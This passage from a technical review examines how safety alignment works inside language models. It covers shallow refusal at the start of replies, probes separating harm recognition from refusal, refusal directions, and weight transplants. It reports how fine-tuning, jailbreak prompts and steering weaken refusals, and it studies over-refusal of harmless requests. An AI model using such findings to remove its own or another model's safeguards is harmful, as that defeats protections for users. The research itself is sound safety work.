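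Two later explanations concern the gradient, which determines how each training step changes the weights. Bach and colleagues describe gradient concentration and signal decay. Early tokens in a reply depend on a shorter chain of earlier text, so their training signal reaches the weights more directly. They are also part of the context for every later token, so the weights that affect them collect contributions from many terms of the loss. A late token contributes little beyond its own term, and its signal takes longer, more diluted paths. The signal therefore decays along the reply, and late positions keep most of the base model's behavior.

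Bach and colleagues attribute the decay to a loss that all language-model training shares. That loss can't be the whole reason, because pre-training uses it too and still teaches models to predict tokens deep into a text.

Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, offer an explanation that depends on how predictable a token is. By "autoregressive consistency" they mean the tendency of a model to carry on with whatever the text has already begun. Formally, for any small $\epsilon$ there is a position $t_c$ after which the base model is almost certain of each next token in the training replies:

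$$p_{\text{base}}(y_{t+1} \mid x, y_{\le t}) > 1 - \epsilon \quad \text{for all } t > t_c$$

The theorem assumes this for both refusals and harmful replies. It also assumes that small changes to the weights cause only limited changes in the logits and probabilities, that the gradient stays below some maximum, and that the learning rate is small enough for the number of training steps. The last two conditions together limit how far the weights can move.

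The proof starts from the softmax function. The sensitivity of one token's probability to another token's logit is

$$\frac{\partial p(v)}{\partial z_w} = p(v)\,\big(\mathbb{1}[v = w] - p(w)\big)$$

When one token has nearly all the probability, every one of these values is close to zero. With two tokens, the sensitivity is 0.25 at even odds and about 0.01 when one token has a probability of 0.99. Lyu and colleagues show that the squares of all the values sum to less than $2\epsilon$. If $C$ is the most that the logits can change per unit of change in the weights, the chain rule then limits the effect of the weights $\theta$ on late predictions:

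$$\lVert \nabla_\theta\, p(\cdot \mid x, y_{\le t}) \rVert < C\sqrt{2\epsilon}$$

Late tokens therefore add little to the gradient, and the first training step depends mainly on the opening of the reply. Because all positions share the same weights, that step could still change late predictions, but the same inequality keeps the change small. Late predictions are then nearly as certain as before, with a slightly larger $\epsilon$, so the same argument applies to each later step, and the late distributions remain close to the base model's at the end of training. The argument covers both supervised fine-tuning and direct preference optimisation, a common preference alignment method.

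The theorem limits change at late positions, but Lyu and colleagues assume, rather than prove, that the opening becomes safe. The theorem's main assumption is also much stronger than their data support. On 256 harmful requests, each with a refusal and a harmful reply, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B became more certain after the first few tokens, but the average probability of the next token levelled off at around 0.5. With $\epsilon = 0.5$, the limit above equals $C$, but the quantity it bounds can never exceed $C/2$ for a softmax distribution, so the theorem rules nothing out. Lyu and colleagues accept that the measurements support only a "soft" version of the assumption. They add that 0.5 is high for ordinary language, where many wordings would do equally well. The average could also hide a mixture of almost certain tokens and open choices, in which case the argument would apply only to the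 almost certain tokens.

Training replies that change course can help distinguish the two gradient explanations. If position alone weakens the signal, a surprising turn far into a reply should teach the model little. If predictability matters instead, the turn should produce a strong signal wherever it occurs. Qi and colleagues had already run a similar test, training on replies that began harmfully and then switched to a refusal. The aligned model then diverged from the base model at greater depths and often became more robust. This favours predictability, although the switches were not spread over very long replies. The benefit also fades as the harmful text gets longer. In later tests on Gemma-2-9B, a model trained this way refused 47 to 61 per cent of the time after 500 tokens of harmful text, compared with at most about 1 per cent for the ordinary chat model.

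### How much of alignment is restyling

None of this says how much of the aligned model's behaviour a change in wording could reproduce. *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* measures that by freezing all the transformer layers of a base model and training only an addition to its final readout matrix:

$$z = (W_{\text{base}} + \Delta W)\,h$$

Here $h$ is the base model's final vector after normalisation. The researchers train the modified model to match the aligned model's output distribution, because training on outside examples might have added knowledge that the aligned model never had. The modified model still computes the same vector from the same text, but it can choose different tokens in response. The researchers call what it gains "superficial knowledge" and compare the modified model with the fully aligned one.

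*Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* found that restyling accounted for much of alignment in safety and detoxification, but that tasks requiring reasoning or an understanding of context still depended on changes the readout could not reproduce. The researchers also extracted this superficial part of alignment from smaller models to align larger ones, and used it to restore alignment in models that had lost it.

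"Superficial" here describes where the change is made, and the change need not be small. In a model the size of Llama-2-7B, with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and vectors of 4,096 numbers, $\Delta W$ would have 131 million entries, about 2 per cent of all the weights. A new readout can separate harmful from harmless requests only if the vectors reaching it already differ between them. Its success on safety tasks therefore suggests that, after pre-training alone, the base model's layers already provide much of the information that a refusal requires.

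### Signs of harm further into the reply

Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025) found in *Any-Depth Alignment* that a model still represents internally whether its reply is harmful late in the output, even if safety training barely affects the text there. They stopped harmful and harmless replies every 25 tokens, up to 500, and trained linear probes on the model's internal vectors to tell the two kinds apart.

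When Zhang and colleagues read the vector at the last token the model had written, the two kinds of reply became harder to distinguish as the reply grew longer. They also inserted a second copy of the header, the short marker that starts a chat model's turn, and read the vector there. At the header, the two kinds became easier to distinguish with length, and probes were more than 99.5 per cent accurate across several model families. A visualisation of layer 15 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct showed both trends.

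The high accuracy is partly to be expected, since a longer harmful reply gives the model more harmful text to recognise. The contrast between the two tokens is harder to explain this way, because both follow the same text.

Inserting the header also made refusals more likely. Claude Sonnet 4 refused less than a quarter of the time after 100 tokens of harmful text without the header, but more than 95 per cent of the time with it, even after 500 tokens. The effect was weaker in a DeepSeek model. The probe worked almost perfectly there too, so the model could encode the harm without refusing.

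This result fits the original claim better than Zhang and colleagues suggest when they present it as safety that reaches any depth. Refusal still depends on the beginning of a turn, and the method supplies a new beginning with a header that marks the start of a new reply. The experiment does contradict the idea that low KL divergence late in a reply means the model no longer encodes the harm.

### Safety training that spreads over more tokens

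Safety training can also reach past the first few tokens of a reply. In *SAVeR²*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before they answer. The training rewarded the models for spotting malicious intent during reasoning, keeping both the reasoning and the answer free of harmful content, making the two consistent, and offering useful alternatives. On safety prompts, divergence from the earlier model stayed high as the response went on instead of dropping after the opening, while on general prompts it stayed low.

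In a 7-billion-parameter model, ordinary reinforcement learning with a single reward for safe responses produced safe final answers 98.8 per cent of the time, compared with 98.9 per cent for the new method. But the reasoning passed the benchmark's safety check 27 per cent of the time with the single reward and 78 per cent with the new method. Two models can therefore look equally safe in their final answers even though training affected very different stretches of their text.

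The sustained divergence needs careful interpretation. Sun and colleagues compared each model with its own version before safety training, a reasoning model that had already been through other post-training. Only longer responses contribute to the average at later positions, so the two ends of the curve describe different sets of responses. A model that has learned to discuss risks at length will also diverge for many tokens, whether or not it could recover from a harmful beginning.

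Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *ShallowDefend*, had the model assess the user's intent and state a decision to comply or refuse before replying. They compared the outputs of a trained model and an untrained one under the same instructions. The divergence was spread over the positions where the assessment would normally come, peaked near the decision and then faded. They describe the protection as "shallow by construction" because it still relies on a short stretch of text to determine the rest of the reply.

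Further tests support this. When the researchers inserted the decision to refuse into the output, even the untrained models were safe in all 104 test conversations. When they added harmful text after that decision, the untrained models lost most of their safety within a few tokens. Training made Llama-3.1-8B considerably more resistant to this, but Qwen3-8B only slightly more.

However, Ma and colleagues measured their divergence curve along replies from a chat model that had not received the special instructions, so the text contained no assessment or decision. They used other outputs to mark the position of the decision. The peak shows the token positions where training had its largest effect, but it does not directly show the models diverging as they write an assessment.

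### From token positions to layers

In the same experiment, the untrained model with the special instructions and the chat model without them had identical weights, but their outputs diverged from the first token and remained different throughout. A different prompt was enough to cause this, so divergence over many tokens need not involve a change to any layer.

We can infer just as little about layers from a short token depth, since even the first token passes through all of them. Lyu and colleagues' theorem doesn't help either, because it treats the weights as a single block. Experiments that separate layers suggest that changes at more than one location can produce safety behaviour. A new readout after the last layer reproduces much of it, while Zong and colleagues restored refusals with MLP weights from the middle of the network. Researchers would need to intervene on activations and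 weights to find out whether a training objective that extends token depth also changes the layers behind refusal.

Token depth is more useful for deciding which positions to examine. If the opening words largely settle whether the model refuses, the information that drives the refusal must have reached the last position before the reply, where the model produces its first token. That position is a sensible place to start measuring layers, but the results may not hold at later tokens. Zhang and colleagues found that the same layer separated harmful from harmless replies well at some tokens and badly at others.

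Facts have no counterpart to this kind of depth, because a reply may need a fact, such as Angela Merkel's mother tongue, at its first token or its two-hundredth. Per-token divergence therefore cannot show whether refusal depends on shallower layers than factual knowledge does.

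## Layer-by-layer readouts of harm recognition and refusal

Several groups have examined the vector at the last position of the prompt at each layer to find where harmful and harmless requests begin to differ. They mostly find that the difference appears well before the final layer. It is less clear what the difference represents, because a model that recognises harm is usually also about to say "I cannot", and it is easy to confuse the recognition with the upcoming refusal in a readout.

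### Safety layers

In *Safety Layers in Aligned Large Language Models*, Li, Yao and colleagues (2024) put every request into the same template, which ended with a colon. The vector at the colon is therefore identical for all requests before the first layer, and any later difference must come from information that attention heads copied from the request.

They took 100 normal and 100 malicious requests and drew 500 random pairs of each type: two normal requests, two malicious ones, or one of each. For every pair, they computed the cosine similarity of the two vectors at each layer, which is 1 if the vectors point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. Any two requests differ somewhat, so the normal pairs serve as a baseline. With $n$ and $n'$ for normal requests and $m$ for a malicious one, the gap at layer $\ell$ is the average extra angle

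$$g_\ell = \mathrm{avg}\big[\angle(h_\ell^{n}, h_\ell^{m}) - \angle(h_\ell^{n}, h_\ell^{n'})\big]$$

In four safety-trained models, the gap was close to zero in the first few layers, widened quickly somewhere in the middle, and then levelled off. Li and colleagues call the layers where it widens "safety layers".

The curve shows only roughly where these layers begin and end, so the researchers refined the boundaries by scaling weights. They multiplied the weights of a range of layers by a constant such as 1.15 and counted how many of 721 harmless requests with dangerous-sounding verbs (like "How to kill the process") the model then refused. In Llama-2-7B-Chat, the count rose from 169 without scaling to 297 when they scaled layers 6 to 14, and dropped to 189 when they also scaled layer 5. This procedure assumes that the same weights produce both mistaken and justified refusals.

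Fine-tuning often weakens refusal even if the training data contains nothing harmful. Li and colleagues next tested whether freezing these layers, so that training could not change them, would prevent this. They fine-tuned each model on harmless instructions whose answers began "Sure, the answer is:", with different layers frozen. The table gives the percentage of 520 malicious requests that each model answered afterwards. Before fine-tuning, none of the models answered more than 6 per cent.

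| Model | Safety layers (counted from 0) | Relative depth | Nothing frozen | Safety layers frozen | Layers below frozen | Layers above frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 6–12 of 32 | 0.19–0.38 | 42.7 | 6.2 | 65.8 | 33.7 |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 6–14 of 32 | 0.19–0.44 | 58.9 | 6.7 | 71.0 | 50.6 |
| Gemma-2B-it | 6–11 of 18 | 0.33–0.61 | 54.0 | 6.4 | 57.9 | 44.4 |
| Phi-3-mini | 11–15 of 32 | 0.34–0.47 | 87.7 | 3.3 | 65.6 | 58.7 |

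In Llama-3-8B-Instruct, freezing seven layers preserved refusal far better than freezing the nineteen layers above them. This is fairly strong evidence that the weights in those seven layers matter for refusal.

The protection was much weaker when the training data included malicious examples. After training on 1,000 normal and 200 malicious examples with the safety layers frozen, Llama-2-7B-Chat answered 68 per cent of the malicious requests and Phi-3-mini 79 per cent, compared with 94 and 99 per cent when no layers were frozen. Changing only the other layers was enough to undo most of the refusals, so refusal depends on those layers too.

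The exact boundaries also look doubtful. Li, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM Safety Be Ensured by Constraining Parameter Regions?*, could not identify the ranges when they applied the method to the same four models. They also tested two methods that Wei and colleagues had used to find safety-critical weights, running each with ten different sets of harmful requests. The weights chosen with all ten sets made up 28 to 72 per cent of those chosen with at least one. This overlap fell to between 15 and 37 per cent after they removed weights that also mattered for harmless requests. A seemingly small, fixed safety region may therefore depend quite heavily on the requests used to find it.

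The evidence for the gap itself is stronger. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Mitigating Over-refusal for Large Language Models via Representation Intervention*, measured it again in Llama-3-8B-Instruct and in two models not covered by the original study, Mistral-7B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. In all three, the gap was almost zero in the earliest layers and began to widen in the middle layers. However, they took their malicious prompts from jailbreak attacks (prompts designed to get past refusal) and their normal ones from a general instruction dataset, so differences in style or length could account for part of the gap. They didn't test base models or repeat the freezing experiment.

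### Harmfulness and refusal at different tokens

Li and colleagues describe safety layers as the layers where a model recognises malicious requests. But they also found that the vectors at the colon hardly differed between malicious requests, and they connected this with the stock phrases that open nearly all of a model's refusals. The vectors may be similar because the model is about to produce the same words.

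Over-refusal, in which a model declines a harmless request, can help separate the two explanations. Zhang, Chen and colleagues trained probes on the last token to distinguish malicious requests from harmless ones that the models answered. The probes mostly classified harmless requests from an over-refusal benchmark as malicious. For the same requests, the logit lens showed both "sure" and "unfortunately" among the top tokens in Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Either the model mistakes these requests for harmful ones, or the vector at the last position mainly encodes the coming refusal.

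*LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (2025) supports the second explanation. A chat model's template adds a few tokens after the user's last word to mark the end of the user's turn. Removing these tokens reduced refusals of harmful instructions from 100 to 85 per cent in Llama-2-7B-Chat, from 96 to 59 per cent in Llama-3-8B-Instruct and from 98 to 81 per cent in Qwen2-7B-Instruct. The prompt still contained the whole instruction, so part of the refusal seems to form at the template tokens.

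The researchers therefore read two positions, the last token of the instruction and the last token of the whole prompt. At each one, they averaged the vectors of harmful instructions that the model refused and of harmless instructions that it accepted. A new vector $h$ then gets a score according to which average it resembles more:

$$s(h) = \cos(h, \mu_{\text{refused harmful}}) - \cos(h, \mu_{\text{accepted harmless}})$$

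The model usually refuses harmful instructions and accepts harmless ones, so only the exceptions can show whether the score reflects harm or refusal. Harmful instructions that the model accepted resembled other harmful ones at the last instruction token, but resembled accepted harmless ones at the last prompt token. Harmless instructions that the model refused resembled other harmless ones at the last instruction token and refused harmful ones at the last prompt token.

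This could still mean that the model's assessment of harm changed between the two positions, so the researchers also ran a steering test. They computed a harmfulness direction at the last instruction token and a refusal direction at the last prompt token. Steering harmless instructions along either direction made the models refuse. To tell the two apart, they appended the question "Could this user prompt cause harm?" and told the model to answer "Certainly" if so and "No" otherwise. Steering a harmless instruction along the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while steering along the refusal direction generally left it at "No".

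This test gives stronger evidence about the harmfulness direction than about the refusal direction. The harmfulness direction made the model say "Certainly", an agreeable word that a push towards refusing would make less likely. That is good evidence that the direction affects the model's judgement of the request. The refusal direction is harder to interpret because "No" is both the correct answer for a harmless request and a word that a push towards refusing should favour. The refusal direction could contain some information about harm whose effect this push outweighs.

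Some jailbreak prompts lowered the refusal score but left the harmfulness score high. The harmfulness signal also remained after a model was fine-tuned to accept harmful instructions. The refusal direction was fairly consistent across kinds of harm, while the harmfulness direction could vary.

The result at a given layer therefore depends on which token is measured, as it does in the middle of a reply. Reasoning models add more positions to measure, and *Towards Mitigating Deceptive Safety Alignment in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) applies the pairwise cosine method both where the reasoning begins and at the final answer. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* averages its scores over the middle layers when it compares token positions, so it does not establish whether harmfulness is encoded at an earlier layer than refusal.

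### Recognition and execution axes

Wu, Xie and colleagues (2026) claim in *Knowing without Acting* that harm recognition and refusal are tightly linked in early layers and become independent in deep ones. They tested Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Mistral-7B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

To separate the two, they used an existing algorithm to find the attention heads most important for refusal and ran each prompt both normally and with those heads masked. The recognition axis is the difference between harmful and harmless prompts in the masked runs, where the model should no longer be preparing a refusal. The execution axis is meant to isolate the effect of the heads on harmful prompts. Masking changes the vectors for harmless prompts as well, so Wu and colleagues subtract that change:

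$$H = h_{\text{masked}}^{\text{harmful}} - h_{\text{masked}}^{\text{harmless}}$$

$$R = \big(h_{\text{normal}}^{\text{harmful}} - h_{\text{masked}}^{\text{harmful}}\big) - \big(h_{\text{normal}}^{\text{harmless}} - h_{\text{masked}}^{\text{harmless}}\big)$$

In practice, they trained a linear probe for each contrast, and by their own derivation the probe's direction approximates the difference.

In early layers, the two axes pointed in nearly opposite directions, with a cosine similarity of about -0.9. The similarity moved towards zero with depth and, in the deep layers, came close to the range for random pairs of vectors. Wu and colleagues interpret the early values as a reflex in which recognising harm suppresses the reply. They interpret the late values as a separation that lets a model recognise harm without refusing.

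The early values may partly result from the definitions. Rearranging the second equation gives

$$R = \big(h_{\text{normal}}^{\text{harmful}} - h_{\text{normal}}^{\text{harmless}}\big) - H$$

The execution axis therefore contains the recognition axis with a minus sign. Suppose that harmful and harmless vectors differ by 1.0 in a normal run and by 1.2 along the same line in a masked run. Then $R$ is $1.0 - 1.2 = -0.2$, and its cosine similarity with $H$ is -1. If masking had reduced the difference to 0.8, the similarity would be +1. Because cosine similarity ignores length, even a small effect of masking can produce a value of -1 or +1. The measured -0.9 shows that masking had some consistent effect, but a reflex isn't needed to explain it.

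The values in deep layers are also weaker evidence than they might seem, because random directions in a large space are usually close to perpendicular. With 4,096 dimensions, about 95 per cent of random pairs fall within two degrees of a right angle. *LLM-VA* (2026) reports angles of about 90 degrees between a direction for whether the model will answer and one for whether the request is benign. Such results are consistent with two separate signals, but a poorly estimated direction would also look perpendicular to everything else. *LLM-VA* gave later layers higher scores for their relevance to safety decisions, whereas the work on safety layers emphasizes middle layers.

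Steering is a better test of whether the axes are independent. Wu and colleagues wrote 100 prompts that could be read as innocent or harmful, then steered the models along the recognition axis. Harmful interpretations rose from 4 to 42 per cent in Llama, from 27 to 74 per cent in Mistral and from 8 to 96 per cent in Qwen. About a tenth of these were refusals in Llama, and the rest were darker replies with warnings. In Mistral and Qwen, about 93 per cent were refusals. Recognition without refusal was therefore common in Llama and rare in Mistral and Qwen, as long as the refusal heads were working.

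The execution axis also had uneven effects. Pushing along it made Llama refuse 96 per cent of harmless prompts from one dataset and 64 per cent from another, up from zero in both cases. Mistral refused 42 and 6 per cent, and Qwen 18 and 28 per cent. The direction can therefore cause refusals without a harmful request, but this doesn't show that all three models use it to the same extent, and the differences are hard to reconcile with a universal pattern across layers.

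### Refusing for lack of knowledge

Models also decline questions because they don't know the answer. Son, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, asked whether this kind of refusal works the same way as safety-based refusal.

The researchers built 213 sets of four closely matched prompts. In a set based on "How can I find the phone number for [target]?", one prompt names someone who doesn't exist, so the model should say that it doesn't know. Another names a real but sensitive target, so the model should refuse for safety or privacy reasons. Each of these two prompts has a control that names an ordinary target the model can answer about. The researchers kept only sets in which all six models refused and answered as intended. The models were Llama-3-8B-Instruct, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, Gemma-2-9B-it and a further-trained version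 of each, so they represent only three model families.

For each type of refusal, the researchers computed a difference-in-means direction between the refused prompts and their controls at the last prompt token.

The knowledge direction and the safety direction were similar. Their cosine similarity peaked at 0.70 to 0.79, depending on the model, at a relative depth of 0.25 to 0.50, and remained fairly high in later layers. Shared wording is unlikely to explain this, because the raw vectors of the two refused prompts were slightly less similar to each other than those of their controls at every layer.

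Son and colleagues then split each direction into a part along the line halfway between the two and a remainder. At the peak layer, the shared part had a length of 0.92 to 0.95 and the remainder 0.32 to 0.39. These numbers add nothing to the cosine similarity $c$, because for two directions of length 1 they follow from it directly:

$$\text{shared part} = \sqrt{\frac{1+c}{2}}, \qquad \text{remainder} = \sqrt{\frac{1-c}{2}}$$

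Even two perpendicular directions would each have a shared part of 0.71. The similarity of 0.70 to 0.79 is substantial without this step, and it is the better number to quote.

A probe trained to separate safety refusals from their controls was 80 to 86 per cent accurate on knowledge refusals, but a probe trained on knowledge refusals was only 58 to 63 per cent accurate on safety refusals, where guessing would give 50. Son and colleagues conclude that safety refusals rely more on the shared signal and knowledge refusals more on a signal of their own. The difference may instead come from the wording of the prompts, because a probe uses whatever separates its training examples most easily. Knowledge probes reached about 95 per cent on their own task, perhaps because a made-up name is easy to detect, and that cue would not help with a real but sensitive target. The difference was already present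 in early layers, which would also fit a cue in the wording.

To find where the two types separate, Son and colleagues took the part of the knowledge direction that was specific to that type in the final layer and measured how far the vectors at each layer had shifted along it. Both types stayed near zero through most of the network and split sharply in the last few layers. Under the logit lens, the shared direction favoured words such as "sorry" over "sure", while the difference between the types separated "presently" from words such as "illegal" and "privacy". These results suggest that the model first commits to refusing and later specifies why, a pattern the researchers call "commit-then-specify".

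The second half of that account is less certain. The remainder of 0.32 to 0.39 shows that the two types already differed at the peak layer, although perhaps along another direction. The measure of late separation also depends on the length of the vectors, which often grows through a transformer, so the same proportional difference would look larger near the end. The separation still appeared mostly late when the researchers defined the direction at other layers, but this check doesn't correct for the growth in length. A safer conclusion is that the reason for refusing takes on its output form late, while the model may have distinguished the two types much earlier.

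Adding either direction at the peak layer generally increased refusals of ordinary control prompts, strongly in the further-trained Llama but only slightly in the further-trained Gemma. Adding only the type-specific parts changed the reasons the model gave in sample replies.

This study applies one method at one token position to two kinds of refusal, which makes their depths unusually easy to compare. But it does not compare refusal with factual recall. To decline to give a phone number for someone who doesn't exist, the model must detect that it lacks a fact, and the layers that do this may not be the ones that retrieve facts.

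### Whether base models recognise harm

Li and colleagues also measured the gap between normal and malicious requests in the base versions of Llama-3-8B, Llama-2-7B and Gemma-2B. They found no noticeable gap at any layer and concluded that base models cannot tell the two apart. If so, post-training would teach models to recognize harm as well as to refuse.

The first weakness of this inference is that the vectors came from the last token of the prompt, where chat models mainly encode whether they are about to refuse. A base model rarely refuses, so it should show little difference between harmful and harmless requests there, even if it recognises harm at the last word of the request. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* examined only post-trained models, so it gives a reason to look at that earlier token in base models but doesn't show whether they encode harm there.

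Another weakness is the measure. Li and colleagues acknowledge, when they discuss how to locate the safety layers, that cosine similarity discards part of the information in the vectors. A simple calculation shows how much it can miss. Suppose that every vector has 4,096 dimensions and consists of a common part of length 10, a part of length 4 that is specific to the prompt and random in direction, and a harm part of +0.5 or -0.5 along one fixed axis. If these parts are at right angles, the similarities are

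$$\cos(n, n') = \frac{100 + 0.25}{100 + 16 + 0.25} \approx 0.862, \qquad \cos(n, m) = \frac{100 - 0.25}{100 + 16 + 0.25} \approx 0.858$$

The two angles differ by half a degree, which is too small to see on most plots. Along the harm axis, though, the random part typically contributes only about $4/\sqrt{4096} \approx 0.06$, so the two groups would hardly ever overlap and a probe could separate them almost perfectly. Real vectors are less regular, but Wang and colleagues encountered a similar problem in their study of emotions.

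The retrained readout reproduces much of safety alignment from a base model's final vectors, which is some indirect evidence that base models encode harm. However, the readout learned from an aligned model, and it used vectors from throughout the reply as well as from the end of the prompt.

The missing gap does show that post-training changes what the model computes at the last prompt token. This change may not be specific to safety training, because the chat models also learned to follow instructions in general. The most direct test would train probes on a base model at the last token of the request, using harmful and harmless requests matched in wording. Comparing refusal directions in a base model and its post-trained version would help show what training adds.

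### From readable information to the cause of refusal

The readouts alone cannot show which layers cause refusal, because a vector can carry information that no later layer uses. Steering provides only partial evidence, since the model may not normally create the signal at the layer where researchers add it.

Freezing layers during fine-tuning shows that changing their weights can damage refusal, but the damage may occur because the changes disturb something that later layers need. Removing or replacing the signal at one layer at a time, or copying weights between models as Zong and colleagues did, tests more directly which layers produce refusals.

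## Interventions on activations and weights that carry refusal

*Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) found that one direction in the residual stream mediates refusal in 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion parameters. Since then, some researchers have looked for further directions that mediate refusal. Others have moved weights between models to find which layers have to change before a model refuses.

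### One direction or several

Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, replied that several directions mediate refusal. Instead of subtracting average vectors, they used gradients to search for directions that control refusal, and found that such directions fill whole cones. A cone of dimension $n$ contains every direction $r$ that can be built from $n$ perpendicular vectors $b_i$ without negative weights:

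$$r = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \lambda_i b_i, \qquad \lambda_i \ge 0$$

A negative weight would push against refusal, so this rule keeps every direction in the cone pointing towards refusal. To test a cone, the researchers sampled 256 directions from it and checked how well each controlled refusal. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* reports working cones with up to five dimensions in all the models tested, which came from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families. According to the study's project page at the Technische Universität München, cones in the smaller Qwen models lost effectiveness faster as the number of dimensions grew.

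The disagreement is more about the shape of refusal than its size, since even five dimensions are only about 0.1 per cent of the 4,096 in a Llama-3-8B vector.

The work on cones also weakens the common argument that nearly perpendicular directions are independent. Wu and colleagues relied partly on this argument to treat recognition and execution as separate in deep layers. Wollschläger and colleagues show that perpendicular directions can still affect each other, since a change along one can alter what later layers write along the other. They propose a stricter criterion for independence that accounts for these indirect effects, and some of their refusal directions met it.

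Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, compared eleven kinds of non-compliance. The prompts included requests for hate speech and help with crimes, incomplete questions, tasks beyond the model's abilities and questions that treat the model as a person. For each kind, they computed a difference-in-means direction from 32 prompts that call for non-compliance and 32 harmless ones. In Gemma-2-9B-it, the directions for two different kinds typically had a cosine similarity of 0.4 to 0.6.

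Yet steering along any of these directions had much the same effect. Refusals of harmful and harmless prompts rose together, and the directions differed mainly in whether the model declined by citing a policy, asking for missing details or deflecting. Joad and colleagues conclude that all the directions act as one control over whether the model refuses. But both refusal rates were close to their maximum in the main comparison, which would hide smaller differences.

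The similarity scores are weaker evidence than the steering results because ten of the eleven directions subtract the same average of harmless prompts. Suppose two kinds of refusal have nothing else in common, and their averages are as far from each other as each is from the harmless average. The three averages then form an equilateral triangle, so the two directions meet at 60 degrees and have a cosine similarity of 0.5. This is the middle of the reported range, so the scores alone cannot show that the directions share a refusal signal.

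The models still declined roughly 30 to 50 per cent of the prompts in the non-safety categories after the safety direction was suppressed, which is some evidence that refusal also has separate parts.

Joad and colleagues chose their steering layers by testing on separate prompts. They settled on a layer near the middle of each model (layer 20 of 42 in Gemma, 16 of 32 in Llama-3-8B-Instruct and 14 of 32 in Qwen-7B-Chat).

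### Copying weights from aligned to unaligned models

Zong and colleagues transplanted weights from safety-trained models into matched unaligned ones, using two pairs. In the first pair, the weights came from RealSafe-R1-7B, trained on about 10,000 directly harmful requests and 5,000 jailbreak prompts, and went into DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. In the second, they came from saferlhf_ultra_sft, a fine-tuned Llama model, and went into Llama-3.1-8B.

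For each pair, the researchers took 30 requests from each of three benchmarks, choosing only requests that the trained model refused and the untrained one answered. A score of 0 means the copied weights transferred no refusals, and 30 means they transferred all of them. The researchers checked every answer by hand.

| Weights copied | RealSafe, TwinPrompt | RealSafe, SGXSTest | RealSafe, AdvBench | Llama, TwinPrompt | Llama, SGXSTest | Llama, AdvBench |
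|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First five layers | 1 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Middle five layers | 8 | 2 | 11 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Last five layers | 4 | 2 | 7 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| First half | 8 | 11 | 10 | 18 | 2 | 10 |
| Second half | 9 | 11 | 18 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Attention, all layers | 5 | 2 | 10 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| MLPs, all layers | 19 | 17 | 27 | 21 | 4 | 17 |

In every column, the MLP weights transferred at least 2.7 times as many refusals as the attention weights. In a larger test with RealSafe, transferring the MLP weights produced 61 refusals out of 100, while transferring the attention weights produced 8. Part of this difference may reflect size, because the MLPs hold about four times as many weights as the attention parts in Llama-3.1-8B and about seven times as many in the Qwen model. Most of the transferable change lies in the MLPs, but a typical MLP weight doesn't necessarily matter more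 than a typical attention weight.

The MLP weights also transferred mistaken refusals. In the larger test, the RealSafe hybrid with all the MLP weights refused 33 of 100 harmless requests, while the hybrid with the attention weights refused 2.

To find which layers carry refusal, Zong and colleagues divided the MLP weights into blocks of four layers. Starting from the unaligned model, they added the block that produced the most refusals, then the block that worked best with it, and so on until they had added every block. They ran this search for each of six combinations of model pair and benchmark, and layers 8 to 11 came first every time.

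The counts behind that result are small. For RealSafe on SGXSTest, layers 8 to 11 tied with four other blocks at 3 refusals. For the Llama pair on the same benchmark, no block produced any refusals. The search broke such ties by choosing the block that gave more safe answers of other kinds. In the Llama pair's other two searches, layers 8 to 11 won by 2 refusals to 1 and by 1 to 0. They also led in the larger RealSafe test, with 13 refusals to 11 for layers 20 to 23. The same block won each time, which is notable, but such small margins are weak evidence that refusal is confined to those layers.

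In the larger test with RealSafe, copying the second half of the network transferred 44 refusals, while copying the first half, which contains layers 8 to 11, transferred 24. But in the Llama pair, copying the first half transferred nearly all the refusals that either half could. Layers 8 to 11 may therefore be the most useful block to copy first and still not contain most of what safety training changed.

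The blocks' effects also interacted strongly. In the Llama pair on AdvBench, copying the eight blocks one at a time produced one refusal in total, while copying them together produced 17. In RealSafe, by contrast, seven separate transplants produced 47 refusals in total and the combined transplant produced 27. The Llama blocks seem to depend on one another, while several RealSafe blocks can each trigger the same refusals.

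Zong and colleagues also emphasise that adding a block sometimes reduced refusals, as it did in five of the six searches. On TwinPrompt, for example, the RealSafe hybrid refused 24 of 30 harmful requests with six blocks but 19 with all seven.

These drops may be mostly noise, because the models sampled their answers with some randomness. The RealSafe hybrid with all seven blocks is the same model whatever order the search added them in, yet on the same benchmark of harmless requests, it mistakenly refused 3 of 30 under two of the orders and 6 under the third. The search also keeps the best of several noisy scores at each step, which tends to inflate the running total. At the last step, there is only one block left to choose from, so the total can easily fall back.

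Zong and colleagues describe the safety-trained model in the second pair as fine-tuned from the instruct variant of Llama-3.1-8B, which already follows instructions and refuses some requests. If the unaligned model in that pair was the plain base model, the copied weights would have transferred general instruction-following as well as safety.

### Training refusal in three ways

Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, asked whether the training method affects how a model computes refusal. They trained the base versions of Llama-3.1-8B (32 layers), Gemma-2-9B (42 layers) and Qwen3-8B (36 layers) with three methods. The first was supervised fine-tuning, or plain imitation. The second added reasoning chains to the training examples to explain why a request is safe or harmful. The third, odds ratio preference optimisation (ORPO), uses pairs of replies and raises the odds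 of the preferred one relative to the rejected one.

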